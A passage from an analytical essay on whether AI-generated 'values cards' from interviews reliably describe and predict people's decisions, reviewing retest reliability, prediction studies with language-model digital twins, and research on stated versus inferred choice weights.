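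### What stability and change might mean

Many cards would change if the interview were repeated six months later. If Bridget's stays the same, it may describe her well, or she may just have a settled picture of herself. She may tell everyone the story of the loader and the jammed scanner, and any competent interviewer would turn it into much the same card. The doctors who recognised their stated policies after ten months may have been recognising a similar ideal of themselves. Such a picture can last for decades without affecting what Bridget does when a pallet is in the wrong place.

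Change between interviews is just as ambiguous. Klingefjord and colleagues expect values to "change productively over time" as people better understand what matters to them, enter new situations and notice things they had missed. This is one reason they object to averaging people's values. On their view, a process that gave Bridget the same card at 25 and at 50 might be missing what she had learned.

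But if every mismatch can count as growth, no retest can show that the interview is unreliable. MGE's account of wisdom offers a way to tell growth from unreliability. One value is wiser than another for a situation if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the new value clarifies what was important in the old one or balances it with something else. If Bridget's mismatch is growth, she should be able to explain what "A Fair Try" adds to "Room to Own It". If she has learned that a tired loader doesn't always want another attempt, she can probably say when she noticed.

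People are good at explaining positions they never held, so a third interview would be stronger evidence than a person's own explanation of the change. A change that came from learning should last, while one that came from mood or the chatbot's choice of questions should often disappear. If Bridget's third card resembles the second, she has probably moved on from the first. If it resembles the first, the second more likely resulted from chance features of that day's conversation.

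Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong applied this reasoning to moral dilemmas by questioning 241 of their participants a third time. The changes generally did not last. People who had changed a rating between the first two sessions had about three times the odds of changing it again by the third. Only 16% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. But people have little to learn from a week of imaginary trolley dilemmas. Bridget deals with real mistakes every evening, so learning could explain a larger share of the changes in her cards.

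If the moral graph links a person's two cards, testers can also check whether the person moved towards the card that other participants judged wiser. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, while the kind of learning MGE's designers describe should mostly go towards the wiser card. For this check, testers should recruit people who have not taken part in the voting, because voters have already seen popular cards and stories about people who adopted them, and may just be repeating what they read.

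Two different cards can also both be true. Bridget may care about leaving people room and about sparing them embarrassment, and each conversation may have revealed only one of these values. A low match rate would then mean that a single interview covers too little of what she values. The tester could combine the lines from both cards and see whether the longer list predicts her decisions better than either card alone.

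### How unreliability limits prediction

Even if a card describes something that affects a person's choices, noise in the card will make it worse at predicting those choices. Suppose a tester scores each supervisor's card on how strongly it favors letting people correct their own mistakes, then records how often each supervisor lets them. Both numbers contain some error, because the card might have come out differently on another day and the sample of decisions might include an unusually busy week.

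Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people, with error making up the rest. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated to each other and to the real differences, they add to the variation in each score without making the scores vary together. The correlation that the tester sees is then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of card × reliability of choice).

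With a true correlation of 0.6, a reliability of 0.7 for the cards and 0.8 for the choices, the result is

0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.8) = 0.45.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one score that the other accounts for, which here falls from 36% to 20%. If the cards' reliability were only 0.44, the figure Rubin and Trotter found for the Moral Judgment Interview, the observed correlation would drop to 0.36. Even if the true correlation were perfect, reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 would limit the observed correlation to 0.75.

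Averaging helps, because errors partly cancel. If one measurement has reliability *r*, the average of *k* of them has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Averaging three interviews with a reliability of 0.44 each would give a reliability of about 0.70. By the same arithmetic, the sets of value questions, with individual reliabilities of 0.66 to 0.84, reach 0.85 to 0.94 when all three are combined. Decisions need even more averaging: if a single decision has a reliability of 0.3, the tester needs about ten from each supervisor to reach 0.8. Bridget's three decisions, about the rota, the report and the pallet, would reach only 0.56.

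A tester can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. With the reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.30 implies a true correlation of about 0.40. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the reliabilities. If the tester had wrongly put the reliability of the cards at 0.3, the same data would imply a true correlation of 0.61, and the cards would seem much better than they are. This could easily happen with a retest after six months, because anything the supervisors had learned in that time would count as error. For decisions made soon after the first interview, the tester should use the retest at one month.

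The corrected figure helps a project decide what to improve. If it is high, better interviews or more of them should make the cards more useful. If it is still low, the project needs a different kind of statement. The correction doesn't help an AI system that works from a single card, because the system has to use that card with its errors.

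## Predicting decisions from interviews with language models

A tester can find out how well Bridget's card works despite its errors by having a language model predict her decisions from it. The model reads her card, or the whole interview, and then a description of a decision it has not seen, such as what to do about the mis-sorted pallet. The tester compares the model's prediction with what Bridget did. This test bears directly on influence, the claim that the things on the card affect what she chooses, which recognition tests and repeated interviews do not settle.

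Several research groups have run such tests with interview transcripts or survey answers instead of cards. In some experiments, predictions that used the interview were no more accurate than a guess based on what most people choose, and in others they were much more accurate. The results seem to have depended a lot on what the model had to predict.

### The share of available improvement

Suppose a model reads the cards of Bridget and a hundred other supervisors and predicts 68% of their answers correctly, while the majority baseline gets 60%. When the supervisors answer the same questions two weeks later, they repeat their first answer 80% of the time, which is the retest ceiling.

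A project could report that the model reached 68 ÷ 80, or 85%, of the ceiling. That makes the cards sound nearly complete, but the majority baseline reaches 75% of the ceiling without anyone reading a card. The share of available improvement leaves out what the baseline already achieves:

(accuracy − baseline) ÷ (retest ceiling − baseline) = (68 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 40%.

The baseline should be the best method that ignores the cards. If a model given only the supervisors' ages and job titles got 65% right, the cards would account for 3 of the remaining 15 points, or 20%.

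A predictor's accuracy can exceed the retest ceiling. Suppose that in one situation Bridget asks the person to try again nine times out of ten, and the exceptions are random. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts "try again" will be right 90% of the time. Participants who chose between kidney patients in Boerstler and colleagues' study showed a gap of about this size on the controversial pairs. A share of the ceiling above 100% is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

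The formula also becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the baseline. If 78% of supervisors choose the same option and people repeat their own choices 80% of the time, one percentage point gained by chance counts as half of the available improvement. This is another reason to test cards on decisions that people disagree about.

### An hour's interview and 25 dilemmas

Su, Liu and Hu (2026) ran the experiment closest to the one Bridget's card needs, reported in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. They recruited 46 adults, most in their twenties and about half in China, and had a language model interview each one in writing for about an hour. The interviewer asked one open question on each of ten fixed areas, such as value conflicts, decision-making, fears and relationships. After reading the answers, it asked three to five follow-up questions that quoted the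 participant's words, then wrote a summary of the person.

The participants next answered 25 questions about what they would do in everyday scenes where values or obligations conflict. One concerned a friend who keeps cancelling plans. Seventeen questions offered three or four courses of action, seven used a five-point scale, and one involved ranking five options. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, then predicted each person's answers from different parts of the interview.

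Su and colleagues compared these predictions with two baselines. In the first, GPT-5 answered the questions as an ordinary person would, with no information about any participant. The second, the majority baseline, used the most common answer among the remaining participants.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten core questions and answers | 39.5% |
| Full transcript, including follow-ups | 40.0% |
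| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 39.2% |
| Majority baseline | 40.7% |

None of the differences was statistically reliable. Predictions were 0.8 percentage points better with the full transcript than with no information, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 4.1. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, a model from another company, did slightly worse with the full transcript than with no information, and five points worse than the majority baseline.

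The participants answered the questions only once, so the retest ceiling is unknown. Since the transcript scored just below the majority baseline, its share of the available improvement would be slightly negative whatever the ceiling was. But the ceiling affects how large a benefit could have gone undetected in the small sample. With the no-information score as the baseline, a gain of 4.1 points would be 10% of the available improvement if people repeat their answers 80% of the time, and 38% if they repeat them 50% of the time.

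Prediction accuracy could have a low ceiling here. Ten of the questions formed five pairs, each posing the same trade-off in two forms, and participants took the same side both times in only 33% of pairs. Some participants probably had good reasons to treat the two forms differently, so this figure is no substitute for a retest, but it suggests that some of what GPT-5 failed to predict was not very stable.

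The second group of participants, 26 people, also answered four fixed follow-up questions. One asked them to name a principle they usually follow and describe a time they broke it, and another asked about a time when money, time or other people's expectations had forced a compromise. These two questions come close to asking Bridget when she did the opposite of "Room to Own It". GPT-5 cited the answers to the fixed questions in more than half of its multiple-choice predictions. Its overall accuracy was 39.4% with the fixed follow-ups and 40.2% with the adaptive ones, again not a reliable difference, even though the fixed questions look like a promising way to learn what guides choices.

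### What the transcripts lacked

A wrong prediction can come from a poor interview or from a model that misread a good one. To find out which, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, audit the 17 multiple-choice questions in two ways.

In the informed audit, Claude examined all 453 wrong predictions that GPT-5 had made from the full transcripts. It saw the transcript, the person's real answer, and GPT-5's answer and reasoning. It first decided whether anything in the transcript would lead a careful reader to favour one option over the others, and for 85% of the errors it found nothing that would. In another 4%, GPT-5 had overlooked a relevant passage. In 4% it had failed to combine passages from different parts of the interview, and in 7% it had found the right passage but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

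In 60% of the cases that make up the 85%, the transcript contained something related, usually a general disposition that did not settle the matter. The audit also excluded any passage that supported GPT-5's wrong answer as strongly as the right one. The figure therefore combines interviews that left a topic out with interviews that pointed in an unhelpful direction. In a values interview, these two failures call for different responses. If Bridget never mentioned deadlines, the chatbot should ask more questions. But if she sincerely said that she always leaves people room and then re-sorted the pallet, more questions of the same kind may produce the same answers.

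Knowing the outcome can also make evidence easier to find. Claude found relevant evidence for 63% of the correct predictions it checked and only 15% of the wrong ones. In the blind audit, Claude therefore saw only the transcript and the question for each of the 782 pairs of participant and question. It recorded whether the transcript contained evidence and which option that evidence favoured.

This time it found evidence in 52% of cases, though the participant had said something explicit about the kind of situation in question in only nine of the 782. Where there was evidence, the option it favoured matched the person's answer in 35% of cases. Random guessing would have matched 25% to 33%, and the majority answer matched 48.3% of the same cases. GPT-5 was about equally accurate where the blind audit had found evidence (43.1%) and where it had not (41.0%).

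Comparing 35% with 48.3% is a slightly unfair test of the transcripts, because a sensible predictor would start from the majority answer and depart from it only when the evidence was strong. GPT-5 could have done this, but it still gained nothing from the transcripts.

A second auditor, a model from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, got similar results. It found that 90.5% of errors lacked useful evidence, and it found a match of 34% where evidence existed. No human checked either set of judgements. The two models agreed only moderately on which cases contained evidence, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

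The interviews did contain information about the participants. GPT-5 was also given two guesses at each person's type on the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 personality types. It was right for 15 of the 46 participants when it read only the core answers and for 25 when it also read the adaptive follow-ups. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews elicit traits but not decision policies.

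The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. Participants reported their own Myers–Briggs types and could give two if they were unsure, so the types are a rough target. The follow-ups raised GPT-5's accuracy on the Big Five, the traits personality researchers mostly use, by only 1.3 points, well within chance. Still, a transcript can apparently reveal something about a person without helping anyone predict what they will do about a friend who keeps cancelling.

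### Two-hour interviews and survey answers

A much larger study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026), seems to contradict this. In it, 1,052 US adults each spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer about their life story and their views on society. Claude Opus 5.5 then read each transcript and answered questions as that person. The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey covering politics, religion, family, work and confidence in institutions. The researchers had removed 27 questions that closely resembled something in the interview. Participants answered the survey themselves and repeated it two weeks later.

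The last column of this table applies the improvement formula to the published accuracies, with the most common answer as the baseline.

| What the model read about the person | Accuracy | Share of available improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (most common answer) | 59.3% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 5% |
| The interview with 80% of it removed | 67.1% | 39% |
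| A bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% | 47% |
| The full interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

With the full interview, the model predicted people's answers 87% as accurately as people reproduced their own. This overstates the model's performance, since always choosing the most common answer reaches 75%, but the model still achieved about half of the possible improvement over that baseline, which is substantial. If Su and colleagues' transcripts had raised accuracy by ten points, even 46 participants would have been enough to detect it.

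Both results can hold because the two groups asked different kinds of questions. Survey questions are often about facts and settled attitudes, which people mention when they tell their life story. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one scored question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four more. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Su and colleagues' participants said very little that settled a dilemma in that way. Someone can describe their loyalty to friends at length without revealing whether they would confront the friend who cancels, put up with it or drift away.

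Interview length is a less likely explanation, because Park's simulations kept most of their advantage even with four fifths of the transcript removed. The choice of model may have contributed, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5 could differ in how well they use a transcript. But Claude also carried out the blind audit, where it was poor at telling which option a transcript favoured.

Park and colleagues' own data also include a test of choices, with a result similar to that from the dilemmas. Participants played economic games for real money, including the dictator game, in which a person decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the interviews missed people's choices by 0.28 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave the same error, while people's own repeated choices differed by 0.21, so the interviews provided none of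 the possible improvement over the average. Predictions from demographic details alone had an error of 0.27.

The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal people's "self-understandings and expressed values" without showing how these turn into behaviour when money or reputation is involved. In the terms of Bridget's card, the model may have learned what people regard as worthy without learning how far it influences them. The model was also part of the problem, because it tended to predict more profitable choices than people actually made, and extra information about the person did not correct this. A few games about sharing money with strangers are a narrow sample of human decisions, so they can't show that interviews fail to predict choices in general.

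Three of Park's team co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind. They state that they designed the study and collected the data before founding the company. In any case, the unfavourable result on the games is as prominent in their summary as the favourable result on the survey.

### Telling people apart and getting their answers right

More data might help with questions for which a two-hour conversation is not enough. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins, which are language models that imitate a particular person using data about them. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, economic preferences and reasoning. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes in all, and compared each person's answers with their twin's.

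Peng and colleagues scored accuracy by distance. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 gets 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, a model given no information about the person 0.734, and random answers 0.629. An earlier test of twins from the same data reported that the twins reached 88% of people's own consistency, but Peng and colleagues point out that it did not compare them with demographic profiles. On their new questions, twins built from hundreds of personal answers were only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the model given demographic facts.

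The twins look better on correlation, which measures how well their answers tracked the differences between people. The average correlation across outcomes was 0.20 for the full twins, 0.15 for the demographic profiles and 0.08 for the model without personal information. All three are low, but the twins did contain some information about individuals that the profiles lacked.

A model's predictions can correlate better with people's answers without becoming more accurate. Suppose Bridget and a colleague rate, on a seven-point scale, how often they let staff fix their own mistakes. Bridget answers 4 and the colleague answers 2. A model given only their jobs predicts 3 for both, so each prediction is off by one point. A model given their cards predicts 5 for Bridget and 3 for the colleague. These predictions correctly place Bridget higher, but each is still off by one point.

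The correlation is the more sensitive measure of whether cards contain anything true about individuals. But an assistant acting on Bridget's behalf has to get her choice right, and knowing that she is more patient than a colleague isn't enough to decide what to do about the pallet. A study of cards should therefore report both figures.

The twins also resembled one another too much. Their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers the model gave without personal information than to those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues later ran a similar check on 200 of their participants. Simulations that used both interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, so personal information can sometimes move a model's answers away from its default. The survey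 questions in this check were closer to what the participants had already talked about, which may be why personal information worked better here.

### Better conversations and better evidence

A values interview depends on follow-up questions, so it matters whether they improve the predictions. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American homeowners to one of two spoken interviews about replacing windows and doors. An AI interviewer asked 139 people follow-up questions based on their answers, while the other 154 answered fixed questions on the same topics. Afterwards, everyone rated two mailed advertisements and two commercials, and ranked two sets of marketing claims.

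People spoke for almost twice as long in the adaptive interviews and covered more topics, but twins based on these interviews predicted people's ratings with an accuracy of 0.743, compared with 0.742 for twins based on the fixed questions. The rankings showed no difference either. This agrees with the comparison of adaptive and fixed follow-ups among Su and colleagues' participants, although that comparison involved advertisements for windows, which have little to do with people's values.

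*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas) compared written prompts with having a language model draw out people's preferences, allowing the same time for both. According to Su and colleagues, the model-led method did not do significantly better on moral questions. Follow-up questions may still be useful for writing values cards, and may be the only way to get from "Abortion is murder" to anything a card can list. But a project can't assume that a card from a deeper conversation will predict decisions better.

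When Deng and colleagues gave a twin the person's reaction to one advertisement, its accuracy for the other advertisement of the same type rose from 0.743 to 0.787. The reaction may have helped partly by showing whether the person tends to give high or low ratings. That can't help with the rankings, where the gain was small and could have been chance. Still, to predict what Bridget will do about the report, asking what she did about the rota might help more than spending another ten minutes on what she values.

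The researchers also gave the twin the person's own explanation of the answer it had to predict. Accuracy for the ratings rose only to 0.815. For the rankings, the twin put 81% of the pairs of claims in the right order. The researchers had asked people to explain their first choice, and a predictor given that choice would get 83% by guessing the order of the other two claims. Even a fresh, specific explanation of a decision therefore left much of people's answers unexplained, and it is harder to predict a decision from a card that someone wrote months earlier about a whole class of decisions.

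The twins' errors followed a pattern. A language model rated the twins' explanations as more analytical than the people's, especially for images and videos, to which people tended to react quickly. In the 31 cases where GPT-5 drew the wrong conclusion from a suitable passage, it similarly predicted that people would follow rules, repair friendships and honour every obligation, when they often did something more pragmatic. Values cards could make this worse because they are polished and nearly always favourable. A model that already tends to predict that Bridget will be conscientious would get no evidence from "Room to Own It" that she ever gives up and does the job herself.

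### From interviews to values cards

A values card is much shorter than any of these transcripts, but length alone does not seem to be the problem. Park's bullet-point summaries kept nearly all the accuracy of the full interviews. When Peng and colleagues condensed their participants' answers to about a tenth of the length, the twins performed much as before. The content of the short text matters more. Predictions based on the paragraphs that Park's participants wrote about themselves were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Those paragraphs covered background and personality, though, and participants had not been asked what criteria they use to make choices.

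*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) offers the best sign that a short text about values can predict judgements. Language models read examples of a person's ratings and wrote a description of the values that might explain them. These profiles kept at least 70% of the information in the examples that was useful for predicting the person's other ratings, and they contained more such information than demographic details did.

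The profiles were based on judgements people had already made, so it is less surprising that they predicted similar judgements. They show that plain language can carry the information, but not that an interview can supply it. The researchers leave the question of whether people feel represented by their profiles to future work. For MGE, there is plenty of evidence that people accept their cards, but no published test of prediction in its 2023 trial. A tester could write one text for Bridget from her interview and another from a record of her decisions. If only the second predicted what she did next, the problem would be the interview rather than the format.

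Su and colleagues' result is the most worrying for values cards, but it applies only partly. Their interviewer asked about a person's whole life, and the dilemmas ranged from sharing money to handling a legal case. MGE asks for attentional policies in one scenario, and a card that lists them could help predict which option the person would choose in a similar situation, even where a general account of their fears and relationships could not. Su and colleagues recommend short questions that mirror the decisions to be predicted and concern what people did rather than their ideals. Their four fixed follow-up questions were a partial step towards this but did not improve accuracy, which suggests that questions would have to match the decisions more closely.

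The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and participants answered them soon after the interview. The timing should have made prediction easier, if anything, because people who have just described their values may try to answer consistently. Bridget would make her real decisions weeks later, with a lorry waiting. But she would care about the consequences, and she may be more consistent on her own shift than in a hypothetical situation she has never had to think about.

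None of these experiments gave a model a values card, and none compared the predictions with real-life decisions people later made. The money games come closest to such decisions, and the interviews did not help there. A project that wants its cards to guide an AI system on people's behalf therefore can't cite the 87% from survey research as evidence that the cards will work. Until someone has tested the cards on the kinds of decisions the system would make, it seems right to follow Su and colleagues' advice about simulated people and have the system check with the person before making a choice that depends on their values.

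## How well stated priorities match observed choices

When a language model wrongly predicts what someone will do, the error may come from the model rather than the person's statement. Research on judgement policies avoids this problem by comparing the weights people state with the weights inferred from their choices.

### Inferring weights from decisions

Inferring weights requires many decisions that differ in known ways. Suppose a tester watches Bridget deal with 80 mistakes. Newcomers made half of them and experienced colleagues made the other half, and in half of each group's cases a lorry was about to leave. This invented table shows how many times she asked the person to look again instead of fixing the mistake herself.

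| Who made the mistake | No lorry waiting | Lorry about to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Experienced colleague | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Bridget asked the person to look again in 70% of the cases without a lorry and 5% of those with one, a difference of 65 percentage points. She asked newcomers in 50% of cases and experienced colleagues in 25%, a difference of 25 points. These differences are a simple kind of inferred weight. When there are more facts, or facts that come in degrees, researchers usually give each situation a score:

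score = *w*₁ × (newcomer) + *w*₂ × (lorry waiting) + …

The higher the score, the more likely Bridget is to ask the person to look again. A computer then finds the weights, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, that make her actual choices most probable.

The facts have to vary independently. If newcomers worked only on nights when lorries were waiting, an analyst could not tell which of the two Bridget was responding to. Experimenters therefore tend to invent the situations and ask people what they would choose, which gives them control but means they are not observing decisions made in ordinary life.

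Stated and inferred weights may differ because people lack insight into their choices. In an influential 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what influences their choices, and that their explanations are mostly inferences they make afterwards. If that were generally true, asking Bridget what she attends to would be a poor way to find out what guides her.

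Rakow replies that a mismatch does not necessarily mean this, because either reconstruction of the person's policy may be faulty. Suppose Bridget says that what matters most to her is who made the mistake. The inferred weights seem to contradict her, since the weight for a waiting lorry is more than twice the weight for who made the mistake. But averaging over all 80 cases hides a condition. Whether the person is a newcomer makes a difference of 50 points when no lorry is waiting, and no difference when one is. "If there's time, I go by who it is" would describe her choices very well. Her original answer left out the condition about time, and so does a model that only adds up the effects of the two facts.

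Rakow therefore asks that both exercises be able to capture the process behind the choices. He draws on two criteria, relevance and sensitivity, that Newell and Shanks proposed for judging whether people are aware of something. Relevance means that the question must concern the information that affects the choice, and sensitivity means that it must give people a fair chance to report what they know. If a chatbot never brings up deadlines, it may not learn that they matter to Bridget, even if she knows they do.

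### A hundred choices between homes or films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that earlier studies probably underestimated how well people can describe their own choices. People often take shortcuts when choosing, but those studies used statistical models that assumed everybody weighs all the features of each option and adds them up. Such a model will misdescribe the choices of people who take shortcuts, so even an accurate self-report may not match it.

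The researchers ran five studies with 1,144 US adults, in samples that matched the population in age, race and gender. In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices between two options that varied on nine attributes. Two of the three used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. Everyone had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing but did not mention that they would have to report it.

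Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts. A person might decide everything on one attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they care about, or notice which option is better on an attribute but not by how much. The first two can't be combined with each other, but either can be combined with the third, which makes six methods including full weighing and adding. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices, with a penalty for the more flexible methods, which can fit almost anything. They then averaged the weights, giving most influence to the methods that fitted best. When they tried the procedure on simulated people whose weights they knew, it recovered the weights almost perfectly. Only 40% of the real participants appeared to use full weighing and adding.

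After the 100 choices, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. They also read a description of each shortcut and rated how well it matched what they had done. The correlations in this table are between each person's stated and inferred weights across the attributes, averaged over participants.

| Result | Homes (same choices for everyone) | Homes (different choices for each person) | Films |
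|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated and inferred weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Only the three attributes with the largest weights | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Participants who reported the right combination of shortcuts | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row matters because around half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. The third row addresses a similar concern, that people might know only which attributes they had ignored. Accuracy falls in both rows but remains substantial. Guessing would have produced the right combination of shortcuts about 17% of the time.

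The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. They predicted an average correlation of 0.44 between stated and inferred weights, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The scientists' average prediction for shortcuts, 36%, was almost exactly right. The result for weights may be less of an outlier than these forecasts suggest, since the British doctors who had looked for their own prescribing policies averaged about 0.65 on the cholesterol task.

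Participants might have inferred their weights from remembering their choices, as an outsider could. The other two studies tested this. Each observer saw all 100 choices of one earlier participant and received a bonus for accurately reporting that person's weights and shortcuts. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices.

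The choosers therefore knew something about their priorities that an attentive stranger did not learn from their choices. Morris and colleagues think the choosers probably observed their own thinking, but can't rule out that they relied on memories of earlier choices or on ideas about what kind of person they are. Two findings count against these alternatives. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the chooser. For a values card, the source of this knowledge matters less than the fact that, at least in these studies, asking people brought out information about what influenced their choices that watching them did not.

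People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no personal characteristic the researchers measured reliably predicted it. Questionnaires about how much insight people believe they have didn't predict it either, so Bridget's confidence that she knows herself is poor evidence that she does. Morris and colleagues also excluded 16% to 22% of the people they recruited for the three main studies, for reasons like failing comprehension checks or admitting they had paid little attention. A deployed project would have to write cards for such people too.

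The task was easier than a values interview in two respects. The nine attributes were on the screen throughout, so participants only had to say how much each had counted, while MGE's chatbot must first discover the criteria. Participants also reported on choices they had just made, while Bridget's card is supposed to apply to future mistakes. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of an influence when nobody lists it for them, and that in social choices they may prefer not to know about their own biases or may not want to admit them. The warning about social choices could apply to Bridget's card, "Room to Own It", because almost everything on it concerns how she treats other people.

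Participants could report their weights fairly precisely, but a values card has no place to record them. Read literally, "Room to Own It" gives its four criteria equal weight, as in the second shortcut. Yet Bridget may know that signs of taking over matter to her much more than people's pride in a repair. Asking her to rank the lines would take less than a minute.

### Twenty-seven choices of food

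People showed almost no self-knowledge in a recent study of food choices. In *What You Bring to the Table*, Farber (2026) had 471 students and paid US adults make 27 choices between two foods, which varied on nine nutritional and sensory attributes. Participants also ranked the attributes. For only 12.9% of participants, the attribute they ranked first was the one that seemed to matter most in their choices. Guessing would give 11.1%.

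Some of the contrast with Morris and colleagues probably comes from the number of choices. Suppose someone's choices agree with taste 70% of the time and with the other eight attributes only by chance. A tester who counts which attribute agrees with the most choices will identify taste about 99% of the time with 100 choices, but only about 72% of the time with 27. If the choices agree with taste 60% of the time, the tester will identify it from 27 choices only about 37% of the time, so a person who knew exactly what guided them would usually count as mistaken. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because they found in simulations that they needed about that many to measure an individual's weights.

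Even 37% is well above 12.9%, so a shortage of choices explains the result only if most participants followed no attribute even that closely. This is possible, since Farber could not classify 53.8% of them as using any systematic strategy. Alternatively, participants may have ranked what matters to them in food generally rather than what decided these choices. Someone might sincerely put nutrition first but usually pick the tastier option. That would be worrying for values cards, which also describe general priorities.

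Morris and colleagues' peer-reviewed article is considerably stronger evidence than Farber's undergraduate thesis. Morris and colleagues found a similar pattern in three samples of choosers and checked their statistical method on simulated data. Still, the thesis suggests that people may not know their weights equally well in every domain. Farber concludes that food choices are more complex than other kinds, and food knowledge was the only personal characteristic that predicted whether someone chose systematically. By analogy, Bridget might describe her priorities better on a shift she has run for years than in an unfamiliar job, although experience made no difference to accuracy with homes and films.

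### Values and everyday behaviour

The statements in these experiments concerned particular attributes of particular options. Value questionnaires are closer to a card because they ask about general priorities, and researchers have compared people's answers with their everyday behaviour. Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, say that earlier research usually found weak to moderate relations. They propose that a value relates more strongly to behaviour among people who consider it important. If so, cards should match behaviour better than questionnaires do, because each card records something its owner singled out as important, while a questionnaire also covers values the person hardly cares about.

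The strength of the relation between values and behaviour also depends on the value. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found in three studies that stimulation (wanting novelty and excitement) and tradition relate strongly to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction relate moderately, while security, conformity, achievement and benevolence (concern for people one is close to) relate only marginally.

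Social expectations plausibly explain the weak result for benevolence. Most people help a colleague who asks, whether they rank kindness first or in the middle, because refusing would be rude. But few people observe a traditional holiday unless tradition means something to them. Many values cards are about caring for others, so they may describe the behaviour that depends least on a person's own values.

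The strong correlations are between values and many acts taken together. *Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?*, which summarises this research, reports correlations above 0.62 between students' values and combined measures of hedonistic or traditional behaviour. The students reported their own behaviour, so someone who liked to think of themselves as traditional could have exaggerated both their values and their behaviour. However, the relation remained strong when partners or peers rated the behaviour instead.

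Combining acts strengthens a correlation for the same reason that averaging several interviews makes a card's score more reliable. If a card's score has a correlation of *r* with each single decision, and the decisions have an average correlation of *c* with one another, then its correlation with the average of *k* decisions is

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*).

Suppose that *r* is 0.25 and *c* is 0.15. The card then accounts for about 6% of the differences between supervisors in a single decision. Across ten decisions, the correlation rises to 0.52 and the card accounts for about 27%. A tester who looked at only one decision per supervisor might dismiss a card that describes their general conduct reasonably well. But an assistant helping Bridget with the pallet faces a single decision, so the weaker correlation applies.

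A tester can collect many decisions by asking people to recall what they did or to report it as it happens. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, used both methods. In one study, 703 people reported how often they did each of 209 things, and in another, people reported their behaviour in real time. Real-time reporting would suit Bridget, who could answer a short message during her shift about the last mistake and what she did. She would have less chance to remember herself as more patient than she was.

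### General care goals and specific treatments

Advance care planning faces the same problem of applying general values to single decisions. People record what matters to them so that, if they become too ill to speak, doctors and relatives can make decisions for them. Statements about keeping one's dignity or being free from pain have often been too general to settle whether a particular patient should have a particular treatment.

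*Recognizing difficult trade-offs* (Howard, Bansback and colleagues, 2017) measured the gap between stated priorities and treatment choices in 810 patients aged 50 or over at 20 family practices in Canada. The patients rated the importance of nine considerations for treatment near the end of life on a scale from 1 to 10. They also said what they would want if they needed life support to stay alive, with options ranging from every possible measure, including resuscitation, to comfort care only.

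The ratings barely predicted the choice. Kendall's tau-b, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly, ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 in absolute value. Leaving aside ties, a tau of 0.13 means that, of two patients, the one who rates avoiding a prolonged death as more important will also be the one who prefers less intensive treatment about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The patients stated their values and their preference in the same questionnaire, so they had no time to change their minds in between.

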